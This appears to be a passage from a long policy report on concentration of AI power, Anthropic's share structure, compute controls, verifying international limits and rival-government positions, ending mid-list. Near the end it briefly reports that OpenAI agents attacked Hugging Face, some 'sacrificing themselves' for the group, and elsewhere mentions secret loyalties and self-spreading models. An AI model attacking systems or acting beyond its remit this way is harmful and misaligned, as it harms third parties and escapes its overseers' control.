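Three companies made the best publicly available models. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 scores 150. In October 2026, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. In November the top two places belonged to newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Hong (2026) noted in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

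The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, so Google was between two and three months behind in October. That gap is very small, and Epoch's scores for a single model can differ by as much. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has 166 rather than 169 in Lee's analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. No company was best at everything. Lee found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was better than GPT-6 Astra at software engineering but worse at mathematics. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used a separate set of 206 professional tasks, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but thought it was bad at software engineering.

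Open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of about three months in October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months, or 8 index points, in the first part of 2026. On cybersecurity alone, Mantell and Stewart report a lag of six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute had found four to seven months that summer, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These figures measure different abilities, so they don't establish that the lag is growing. But the gap in ability can widen even if the lag in months doesn't. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag would be a gap of less than five points. The actual gap was eight, presumably because the frontier was moving faster than usual.

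The price of any given AI ability also falls quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of a frontier model within a year of its release. People who can wait a year can therefore get something like today's best AI for very little money, but a company trying to overtake the leader can't wait that long.

Computing power is in fewer hands. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held around a quarter of everything sold since 2022, mostly in chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* The developers that use the chips are often not the ones that own them, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) makes clear. Its estimates for December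 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, are:

| Developer | Computing power in use | Plausible range | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million | Mostly cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million | Mostly cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million | Its parent, Meta |
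| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million | Mostly SpaceX |

The largest user of computing power had less than three times as much as the smallest, which is far from a monopoly. But some developers depend on their rivals. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, which trains competing models and could decline to renew the lease.

Entering the AI race is extremely expensive. Anthropic has committed to $417 billion in future leases of computing power and infrastructure, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

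### Who controls Anthropic

A company's lead is more dangerous if only a few people decide how to use it. Anthropic revealed who those people would be on 26 October 2026, when it published its plans to sell shares to the public. There are five classes of stock, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains the four that matter most for control:

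| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, as well as the founders | At most 49.9% of the vote, however many shares exist |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything, including every director the trust doesn't choose |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

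Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake but would keep their say over the Class F share after doing so. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote that share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of the founders for 90 days, while the trust's share never expires. In October the trust had an empty seat and four trustees: the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

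The trust may be a weaker check than its power over the board suggests. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and considers it well suited to ordinary corporate governance but not to AI safety. The trust's founding agreement was not public before the offering, so in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) could only presume that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

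Founders of technology companies often keep control this way, and 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The structure makes it hard for investors to force Anthropic to put profit ahead of safety, and no founder can decide a vote alone. But if the company gained a lasting lead over its rivals, about a dozen people and the directors they had chosen would decide how to use it. Outside shareholders could do little to stop them, so any effective check would have to come from governments, courts, competitors or the company's own staff.

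### Whether the market is heading for a single winner

Economists have good reasons to expect fewer developers. Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so the company with the most customers can spread the cost most thinly. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) raises two main concerns about competition. The market could "tip", with a small lead attracting customers and money that make it bigger. Or a company could use its control of one stage of production, such as cloud computing, to favour its own models. Writing for INET, an economics institute, Korinek urges policymakers to act quickly to prevent one company from taking the whole market.

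Yet Korinek and Vipra also describe fierce competition. Developers charged little more than it cost to run their models, and a company only 17 months old had reached the top ranks, according to a summary, *Korinek & Vipra — Concentrating Intelligence*. Such low prices suggest that customers can easily switch, but a company that charges so little can't pay for its next model out of sales, and may have to give up if it has no rich backers.

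Even then, several companies could survive. Forethought points out that if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two developers can split the market and still cover their costs. Competition law also discourages monopoly. Google's recovery in 2026 is further evidence that a lead can shrink. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September, and about five weeks later Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, which brought Google closer to the frontier than it had been since February. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because Flash models are Google's smaller and cheaper line, but the company had clearly not fallen behind permanently.

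The argument that AI development will have a single winner rests mostly on what might happen next. Mowshowitz describes recursive self-improvement as Anthropic's core business plan and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If one developer achieved recursive self-improvement well before the others, years of close competition would be a poor guide to what followed.

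Some limits on AI would make that outcome less likely. Forethought proposes a rule much like Cotra's, under which the leader would have to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. Governments could also make the leader sell other developers the parameters of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. Rules like these restrict the leading company while spreading power, so not every limit on AI concentrates power.

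### Regulators that own no AI

Carlsmith thinks national regulation can also leave power fairly dispersed, because a regulator can stop or permit a product without owning one. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but doesn't build them, and the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs that competing companies develop. A similar AI regulator would require each developer to present evidence of safety before taking its next dangerous step. Officials would keep each developer's methods secret from its rivals, and the companies would continue to compete. Carlsmith accepts that the power to stop or permit development is worrying in itself, but governments already have this power over many new technologies.

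The comparison between AI and aviation regulation is imperfect because aviation officials have little to gain from favouring one airliner over another, whereas a government wants the best AI for its own army and spies. It might approve military systems too easily, or delay approval for a company that had refused it a contract. The regulator's independence therefore matters at least as much as its technical skill.

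Another common fear is that small companies could not afford to comply. This is a serious problem for rules that apply to every developer, but much less of one for rules that apply only at the frontier. Even a $100 million safety review would add little to the hundreds of billions of dollars Anthropic has committed to computing.

A company that drops out of the AI race concentrates power even less, since it gives up its own. If it instead builds a lead and then uses that lead to do safety work, the risk of concentrating power is greater, because it has to get ahead of everyone else before it can slow down. The companies could also agree to slow down together, though customers have already brought an antitrust suit over the companies' support for the idea.

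Carlsmith is much more worried about worldwide limits. No neutral body has authority over both the United States and China, and neither country would readily show its best methods to inspectors who might pass them to the other. Governments might therefore merge their work into one project, or one state might gain overwhelming military power and impose the rules on others. In both cases, whoever gave permission to develop AI would also control it. This is one of Carlsmith's central concerns about restraint, even when the dominant country or coalition is democratic.

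A treaty that only stops development avoids part of the danger of concentrated power, because nobody has to judge whose system is safe enough to continue. The MIRI researchers' draft treaty would not need a joint project during the ban, but it leaves less room for safety research on new systems. The researchers also want a single project to take over when the ban ends, which would delay the danger until AI became most powerful.

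Limits that bind only democracies could also shift power to authoritarian states. Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have often been too unwilling to admit this.

### One Western project or several

In a research note for Forethought, first published in December 2024, Hadshar and Davidson examined the case for merging the AGI work of the United States and its allies into a single project. They compared the effects on racing, security and the concentration of power.

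A merger would end the race between Western companies, although teams inside the merged project might still compete. Racing does harm by leaving developers less time for safety, but it can also help, since companies that want to look responsible publish safety research and look for faults in each other's systems. Hadshar and Davidson think regulation could remove much of the harm without a merger.

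The effect of merging American AI projects on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining their chips might give America a larger lead, which would leave more time to slow down at the dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, or by blockading Taiwan, where American companies get most of their advanced chips. The merged American project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. If politicians had created it to beat China, they would find it harder to justify a pause.

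Epoch later estimated that the five developers in its table together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, three and a half times as many as OpenAI alone. OpenAI had roughly quadrupled its computing power in each of the previous two years, so combining all five developers' chips would have given the project about the same gain over OpenAI as eleven months of growth at that rate. That is a useful gain, but a year of bureaucratic delay could cancel it out.

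Merging AI projects into one could make security better or worse. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection. But it would be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it harder and sooner. If it grew very large, it would also have more staff and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the resources to steal from the project and would have an even stronger motive. They also see no obvious reason why the government couldn't protect several projects, or require them to protect themselves.

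The effect on power decides the matter for them. With several projects, each has rivals that understand the technology well enough to expose wrongdoing. Each also has a commercial reason to sell its best models, which gives everyone else a share of the power. A single project would lack both, and it would be more closely tied to the government. Someone who wanted to build a secret loyalty into its models would have to deceive fewer outside experts.

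Good design could reduce these dangers. The project might let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law might forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But a monopoly doesn't need to sell good products to survive, as a company facing competition does, so it would sell them only as long as the policy lasted. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a plan that seemed nearly robust enough.

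They conclude that centralising is probably bad on balance, but are very uncertain. They would change their minds if several projects turned out to be impossible to secure, if regulation could not restrain racing between companies, or if China proved unable to speed up in response. Their conclusion also depends on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who shared Tegmark's estimate of more than 90% might accept much more concentrated power for even a modest gain in safety.

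Their conclusion relies on the American government's ability to regulate several companies, which looks somewhat stronger now than it did in 2024. Since then, the government has ordered the temporary shutdown of Anthropic's best models, and several company heads have backed slower development. But this doesn't show that officials could restrain a determined race between companies for years.

Hadshar and Davidson think that the choice between a single AI project and several matters less than how well either is set up. A single project could be limited to training basic models and testing their safety, with private companies doing the rest. Or several projects could remain independent but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. The second option closely resembles Carlsmith's regulator.

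### Whether controlling computing power endangers liberty

Most proposals for worldwide limits would control chips. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj, who played a leading role in advising the US government on export controls for AI chips, objects that supporters usually compare a dangerous race with a harmless delay and overlook that the delay needs an enforcer. Controlling the world's supply of computing power would give that enforcer enormous influence, which it might use to create a permanent authoritarian society. Such a society could contain so much suffering that extinction would be preferable. The risk is especially high while democracy is weakening in many countries.

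Supporters often reply that governments already control uranium without becoming tyrannies. But uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can check a power station without watching anyone who uses its electricity. AI chips can do almost any kind of computing, so an inspector checking whether a group of them is training a forbidden model may have to look into the work of hospitals, banks and ordinary businesses. The essay describes a months-long search for a technical way to detect only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concludes that there probably isn't one.

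Because five companies own most of the AI chips, inspectors enforcing limits on AI could start with a few hundred large sites and leave private homes alone. The MIRI draft's inspection threshold of 16 H100s would be intrusive for cloud companies and their customers, but far less intrusive than monitoring everyone's laptop.

The reach of the rules could grow, however. If officials lowered the limit to keep up with better algorithms, at the rate of improvement that the draft's authors cite, it would fall from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. A year later it would be roughly the power of the best gaming graphics cards. The treaty tries to prevent this by banning research into better algorithms, but then officials have to police what scientists write and teach. Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was secretly doing such research would be much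 scarier than controls on chips.

The danger to liberty therefore depends heavily on how long the limits last. A ban of two or three years could probably concentrate on large data centres. A ban lasting decades would need either ever wider surveillance or an end to progress in algorithms. The essay's author accepts milder measures, such as some export controls and rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers. The author believes strict controls are probably more dangerous than the AI they would prevent, but this is a personal judgement that is not based on an estimate of either risk.

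### Concentration without limits, and what a delay could change

Carlsmith points out that ordinary AI development also risks concentrating power, in both companies and governments, so leaving AI alone would not necessarily protect liberty. A company with far better AI than anyone else, or a head of state with an army of obedient machines, could end up with as much power as any regulator. Limits on AI might prevent this. Even governments that doubt AI could escape control have a reason to accept limits, because an agreement would make it harder for one country to seek military supremacy.

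Delay could also give people time to build protections. Legislators could decide how far to let AI replace soldiers and officials, and engineers could learn to detect secret loyalties. The limits could include safeguards such as several independent oversight bodies, public reporting and an expiry date. These would be easier to enforce against an agency that only inspected AI than against a project that also owned it. An agency that ignored the expiry date would still need police and courts to cooperate, while a project with the world's only superintelligence might not need anyone's cooperation.

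Delaying AI development helps only if somebody uses the time to build protections against concentrated power. People in power can use the time too. A president who wanted to weaken the courts could do so during a pause, and companies could lobby for rules that protected them from newcomers.

The wording of the limit also affects who gains. Suppose governments barred anyone from exceeding the best models of October 2026 but let other developers catch up to them. Since open-weight models were about four to seven months behind, many developers might reach that level within a year, and the leaders would lose their advantage in ability, though not in computing power. The MIRI draft would instead preserve the leaders' advantage, because its ceiling on new training would stop the followers as well, while the leaders could keep using their existing models.

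Letting others catch up would help authoritarian governments as much as start-ups, and it would spread dangerous abilities. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The limits that best disperse power may therefore do less to protect people from misuse.

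### What would show which effect is larger

The gap between the leading developers is the most direct evidence of whether unrestricted development concentrates power. If the same company stayed ahead through several rounds of releases and its lead in index points kept growing, this would suggest that AI research had begun to reward the leader disproportionately. If different companies kept taking the lead, as they did in 2026, the case for expecting a single winner would weaken. Observers would also have to look at models that companies use only internally, since a developer could hide a large lead by not releasing its best model.

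Prices and computing power would provide further evidence. A company that could raise its prices well above its costs without losing customers would have market power. Most AI computing power probably doesn't go to the frontier developers, but Epoch AI thinks the top ones may get a much larger share within a few years. The market would look far less competitive if one of them took most of that increase, or if cloud owners stopped renting chips to their rivals.

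A licensing system would have to run for a while before anyone could judge its effects. Researchers could then count how many developers remained at the frontier and check whether newcomers got decisions as quickly as established companies. They could also check whether the regulator ever refused a system its own government wanted, which would be especially informative. The comparison would be rough because there are so few frontier developers, and they would face other pressures at the same time.

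The institutions that enforce worldwide limits would give early signs of whether those limits concentrate power. It would be somewhat reassuring if inspectors visited competing companies and owned no models themselves, while a plan to merge those companies under one authority would confirm Carlsmith's fear. Governments could first try a one-year agreement covering only the largest data centres. The danger to liberty would look more manageable if the inspectors' powers ended on schedule and had not spread to smaller machines. If officials kept extending those powers without new evidence of danger, thedavidsj's warning would deserve much more weight.

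## Whether limits can be enforced, and lifted again

Even a one-year agreement covering only the largest data centres would require governments that distrust each other to agree. Each would have to prefer shared restraint to a race and be able to detect cheating. They would also need a way to decide when development could safely resume.

### Why two rivals might both hold back

Carlsmith uses an example of two countries to show that the AI race need not be a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In Carlsmith's example, each country believes that if it builds superintelligence and its rival doesn't, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise it will lead the world. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise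 the rival will lead. If neither rushes, the eventual risk of extinction is only 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between one led by the country and one led by its rival.

What a country should do depends on how much it minds being led by its rival. Carlsmith gives no figure for this. Suppose that a government values a world it leads at 100, a world its rival leads at 50, the order in between at 75 and extinction at zero, and that if both countries race, each is equally likely to win. The expected values for that government are:

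| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 67.5 (90% of 75) | 20 (40% of 50) |
| It races | 50 (50% of 100) | 35 (the average of 50 and 20) |

The government should race if its rival races, because 35 is better than 20, and hold back if its rival holds back, because 67.5 is better than 50. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, but will each go after a hare if they expect the others to leave.

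A stag hunt is more hopeful than a prisoner's dilemma because neither side wants to break a working agreement, but each must be confident enough that the other will keep it. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it sees at least a 46% chance that its rival will do the same, so even imperfect inspections could be useful. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since a government that declares cheating inevitable gives its rival a reason to cheat.

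Restraint could even be the best choice against a rival that races. Suppose both countries finished their systems and either system could kill everyone, with independent risks of 50% and 60%. Humanity would then have a 20% chance of surviving. If the survivors lived under the order in between, joining the race would be worth 15, less than the 20 from staying out.

### Beliefs that bring the race back

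The result changes if a government fears its rival's leadership enough. If it valued a world led by the rival at 25 instead of 50, it would need to be 76% confident of the rival's restraint to hold back itself. If it valued that world below about 11, it would do better to race whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

A lower estimate of the danger has a similar effect. Suppose a government thinks that waiting would eliminate the risk, and values its rival's leadership at 50. It should still race against a rival that holds back if it thinks its chance of causing extinction is below 25%. The median AI researcher in the survey that Jones cites put the risk from AI at 5% or 10%. At 10%, restraint would be better only for a government that valued its rival's leadership at more than 80. Carlsmith's example therefore depends partly on its high risks. A government that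 sees no danger and expects to win wouldn't even want an agreement in which both sides slowed down.

Restraint also has to make AI safer. If waiting reduced the eventual risk only to 40%, holding back alongside the rival would be worth 45, and racing would again be better. Governments that want an agreement to last therefore have a strong reason to fund safety research while it is in force.

### What inspectors can see

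Advanced AI needs large numbers of chips that very few companies can make. Most come from TSMC in Taiwan, which relies on machines from the Dutch company ASML. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis from MIRI, relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory to these sites. They could also check satellite images, power supplies and sales records for signs of hidden data centres.

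Chips already sold are harder to find. Smugglers leave no formal records, and governments may refuse to let a rival's inspectors into military data centres. Barnett takes some encouragement from the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. The Americans also cut up B-52 bombers and left the pieces in the desert for Russian satellites to photograph.

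Checking what general-purpose chips are being used for is harder than counting bombers. Inspectors would need equipment that can distinguish forbidden training from ordinary use and that a government can't tamper with. So far, such equipment exists only as prototypes and demonstrations. As a last resort, a country could disconnect its chips and let its rivals confirm that the chips were off, but then nobody could use those chips to run existing models either.

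Research on algorithms is much easier to hide, since it needs no conspicuous factory. Carlsmith compares the problem to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no effective means of verification. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it. The United States might become confident that China was building no new data centres, but it could hardly rule out a secret team improving algorithms on chips that inspectors had missed. If each government assumed the other had such a team, the race would continue in secret and the agreement might collapse early.

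Barnett suggests that inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. Few people can advance frontier AI research, so others might notice if a government recruited several of them into a secret programme. This safeguard would be much weaker once AI could do the research itself.

### How long a violator would need to catch up

A 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, which Carlsmith uses, estimated that better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If the leader pauses and a violator has a fraction s of its compute, the time the violator needs to catch up is:

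t = h · log₂(1/s), where h is the halving time

A violator with 10% of the leader's compute needs 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months. One with 1% needs 6.6 halvings, or about 53 months.

Newer estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that efficiency was improving about threefold a year, judging by the cost of running models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which covers training, gives a best guess of tenfold a year and a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looked at how quickly developers matched earlier models with less compute.

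| Source | Yearly improvement | Catch-up with 10% of the compute | Catch-up with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 27 months | 53 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 30 months | 60 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 12 months | 24 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, lower figure | 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
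| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, higher figure | 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

The faster estimates rest on limited data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also found a median of about tenfold, but its individual results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and it calls the method quite unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still cites a 2024 estimate of two- to sixfold.

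A violator might do worse than these averages because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that ten years of progress may have made very small runs only about 20 times more efficient, compared with a standard estimate of 22,000 times for the whole field. But Epoch AI attributes much of the recent improvement to better training data, some of which other AI models produce. If the leader's existing models stayed in use, a violator could train on their answers, which would help it catch up but not necessarily go further.

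All of these figures may also be out of date, because AI now speeds up the research. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, according to *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Cotra infers in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that algorithms at Anthropic were improving two to three times faster than before. At that speed, the compute needed to reach a given capability would halve in about three or four months instead of eight, and a violator with 10% of the compute would catch up in 9 to 13 months.

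The change was even sharper for OpenAI's models. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Loss also depends on the amount of compute used, so algorithms were not necessarily improving seven times faster.

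A secret project would probably not keep up this pace, since Anthropic has far more chips for experiments and some of the world's best models. If an agreement halved the speed of research, every time in the table would double. But limits on chips alone might not slow research enough. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, AI research kept accelerating with no additional chips or people. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the data are so noisy.

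The number of chips a violator has matters more than the differences between most of these estimates. One per cent of the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 equals 17,000 H100 chips. These would draw roughly as much electricity as 20,000 American homes and would be hard to hide. Someone with 16 chips, the most the MIRI draft treaty would leave uninspected, would need about 11 years at the eight-month rate, but less than three at the 60-fold rate.

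Catching up also only brings a violator to the level at which the leader paused. If danger began at ten times that level of effective compute, a violator with 10% of the leader's compute would need 53 months to reach it, instead of the 27 needed to catch up. An early pause therefore leaves more time before cheating becomes dangerous than a pause that starts just before the danger point.

Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous development for at least a few years, especially if it tightened its compute limits as algorithms improved, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

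### Limiting results instead of compute

One way to keep better algorithms from undermining a limit is to set the limit on training results. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed using pretraining loss to compare developers' progress and pace it. As *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal, each company would commit not to cross an agreed limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A more efficient training method would not loosen the limit, because the limit would apply to the model's loss, however the company achieved it.

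Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but pointed out drawbacks. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 respectively on a measure of general capability. Companies that reached the limit could therefore put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, or develop better training methods while they waited.

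Loss is also harder for an outsider to check, because measuring it requires access to the model, whereas a satellite can photograph a data centre.

### The secrets a safety inspector would need to see

Stopping development is easier to supervise than approving it. Before letting a developer proceed, an inspector has to judge whether its next system will be safe, which may require detailed knowledge of how the developer trains its models. A national regulator could keep that knowledge from competitors, but Carlsmith doubts that governments would trust an international body to do the same. If some of the body's staff came from China or might secretly work for it, the American government would assume that American developers' training methods would leak at once.

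A leak would also shorten the delay the agreement could provide. If the compute requirement normally halves every eight months, stealing a method that halves it would save a secret project eight months of work. More frequent requests for approval would create more chances to steal such methods.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that companies guard their information even when the evaluator isn't a competitor. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. An evaluator can therefore publish a verdict without revealing the secrets behind it, but the Chinese government would have to trust METR's verdict without seeing that evidence. Companies will accept some exposure, though. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's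 loss data would give competitors a clearer picture, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to outweigh this.

Countries could avoid the problem by sharing all their methods, but the leading country would lose its advantage, and Carlsmith expects its security services to find that very hard to accept. He also suggests that AI could help with the checking. In principle, a program could examine a developer's evidence and report only whether it met the standard. But both governments would have to trust the program, which would be no more neutral than an American inspector if it used an American model.

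### What a complete halt gives up

A pure halt, roughly what the MIRI draft treaty proposes, avoids these disputes because inspectors only have to confirm that nobody is training above the limit. They can do much of that without learning how anyone's models work.

A halt gives up safety research on new systems, as well as useful applications that an inspector might have approved. If an agreement has no procedure for approving anything, its members have no orderly way to end it. Carlsmith thinks governments are less likely to adopt such an agreement. If it broke down, the race could resume with the main safety problems unsolved.

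He would prefer a series of limits, with developers having to meet a safety standard before moving past each one. The overseer would also consider how well the agreement was working. If secret projects were catching up, it might accept weaker evidence of safety, because waiting would no longer prevent the danger. This is sensible as long as the overseer has good information, but it would give a government that wanted to move faster a reason to exaggerate rumours of cheating.

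Carlsmith accepts that anything more complicated than a halt might be unworkable at first, and that a halt could still be worthwhile if further progress were dangerous enough. Negotiators could design the approval process during the halt, but they would have to finish before secret research made the halt ineffective, which might leave them only a few years.

### How governments could lose the ability to intervene

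Governments that don't want limits now may want them later. Barnett's August 2026 analysis describes four groups of dangers that could make limits impossible by then.

| What could go wrong | Examples | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| They lose control of the chips | Smuggling, secret stockpiles, chip factories in many more countries | With difficulty |
| Compute limits stop working | Better algorithms, or training spread across many small sites | Almost impossible for algorithms, difficult for spread-out training |
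| Someone builds a dangerous model | A developer trains it, thieves copy it, or it spreads by itself | Almost impossible |
| Limits become politically unattainable | An economy that depends on AI, lobbying, refused inspections, war | Lobbying and refusals can be reversed, but dependence and war are harder |

A dangerous model is hard to eliminate because nobody can prove that they have deleted it. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it can take only a few, so once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips. Barnett therefore argues for stopping dangerous models before training begins.

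He counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to develop a more dangerous successor. Existing models may already meet that definition or be close to it, given how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by October 2026. It isn't clear that this research would soon produce a system capable of causing a catastrophe, but the possibility weakens any plan that leaves all existing models unmonitored.

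Barnett recommends five measures that would not themselves slow AI:

- Keep track of existing chips, and build tamper-resistant location reporting into new ones.
- Keep chip production concentrated, partly through export controls on the machines that make chips.
- Pay for research on equipment that can tell what chips are doing.
- Require developers to report their models' abilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips, and protect employees who report wrongdoing.
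- Begin exchanging information with rival governments, especially between the United States and China.

These measures would cost far less than a halt, though Barnett doesn't estimate how much. He also wants governments to discourage direct sales of chips to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. That would make inspections simpler but give more control to the few companies that already own most of the world's AI chips. The reporting rules and the talks with rivals carry much less risk of concentrating control.

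Barnett concedes that nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips would be too many, or what level of model capability would be too high, and therefore advises acting early. Taken alone, this reasoning could justify almost any precaution. It is more persuasive for measures that governments can easily cancel, such as reporting requirements. Governments could stop collecting reports if the danger turned out to be small, but they could not recall a model that thousands of people had copied.

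### The threat of sabotage

An agreement also needs some response to a country that breaks it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that the fear of sabotage might restrain dangerous projects even without an agreement. If one country came close to a dangerous lead, its rivals could disable its project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centres. The idea is attractive because rivals who distrust each other already have a motive to sabotage such a project.

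Carlsmith thinks such an arrangement looks dangerously unstable, because it would stop working if one side developed good defences against sabotage, and because attacks could lead to a war between nuclear powers. He thinks force might help back up an agreement, and mentions that countries could deliberately build their approved data centres where rivals could strike them. But the threat would work only against projects that rivals could find, so it would do little to stop secret research on algorithms.

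### The positions of the American and Chinese governments

The American government treats AI mainly as a competition. Its action plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*. That September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The executive order of June 2026 took the same approach domestically, although the shutdown of Anthropic's best models that month showed the government would intervene in particular cases.

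China's government speaks more favourably of international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. A safety framework that Chinese authorities issued that September listed loss of human control among the risks. But the government's action plan for global AI governance puts as much weight on access to the technology as on safety and, like the American plan, proposes no limit on how capable models may become.

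In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement had no inspections and did not require either country to give up anything it wanted. A limit on AI training would require much more of both. The United States would have to admit the kind of international inspectors it has opposed, and China might have to accept a freeze while it had fewer advanced chips than the United States.

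Checks on the location of chips may be easier to start with. The 2025 American plan already recommended exploring them to keep advanced chips out of rivals' hands. China probably wouldn't accept them on those terms, but it might consider a version that also let it verify where American chips were.

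## Oversight arrangements that have been proposed and tried

Companies and legislators have proposed other forms of oversight, and a few are in use. A good arrangement would let useful AI reach people, stop a developer from taking a dangerous step, and keep any one company or state from gaining control over everyone else. Critics of limits point out that the last two aims can conflict.

### The pacing plan of September 2026

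Amodei changed his mind about slowing down partly because there were better models to study. He was also alarmed that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. Some of the agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. He wants every frontier developer to act as if this had happened to it.

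His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders the same kind of access as its own employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models, as well as the finished models.
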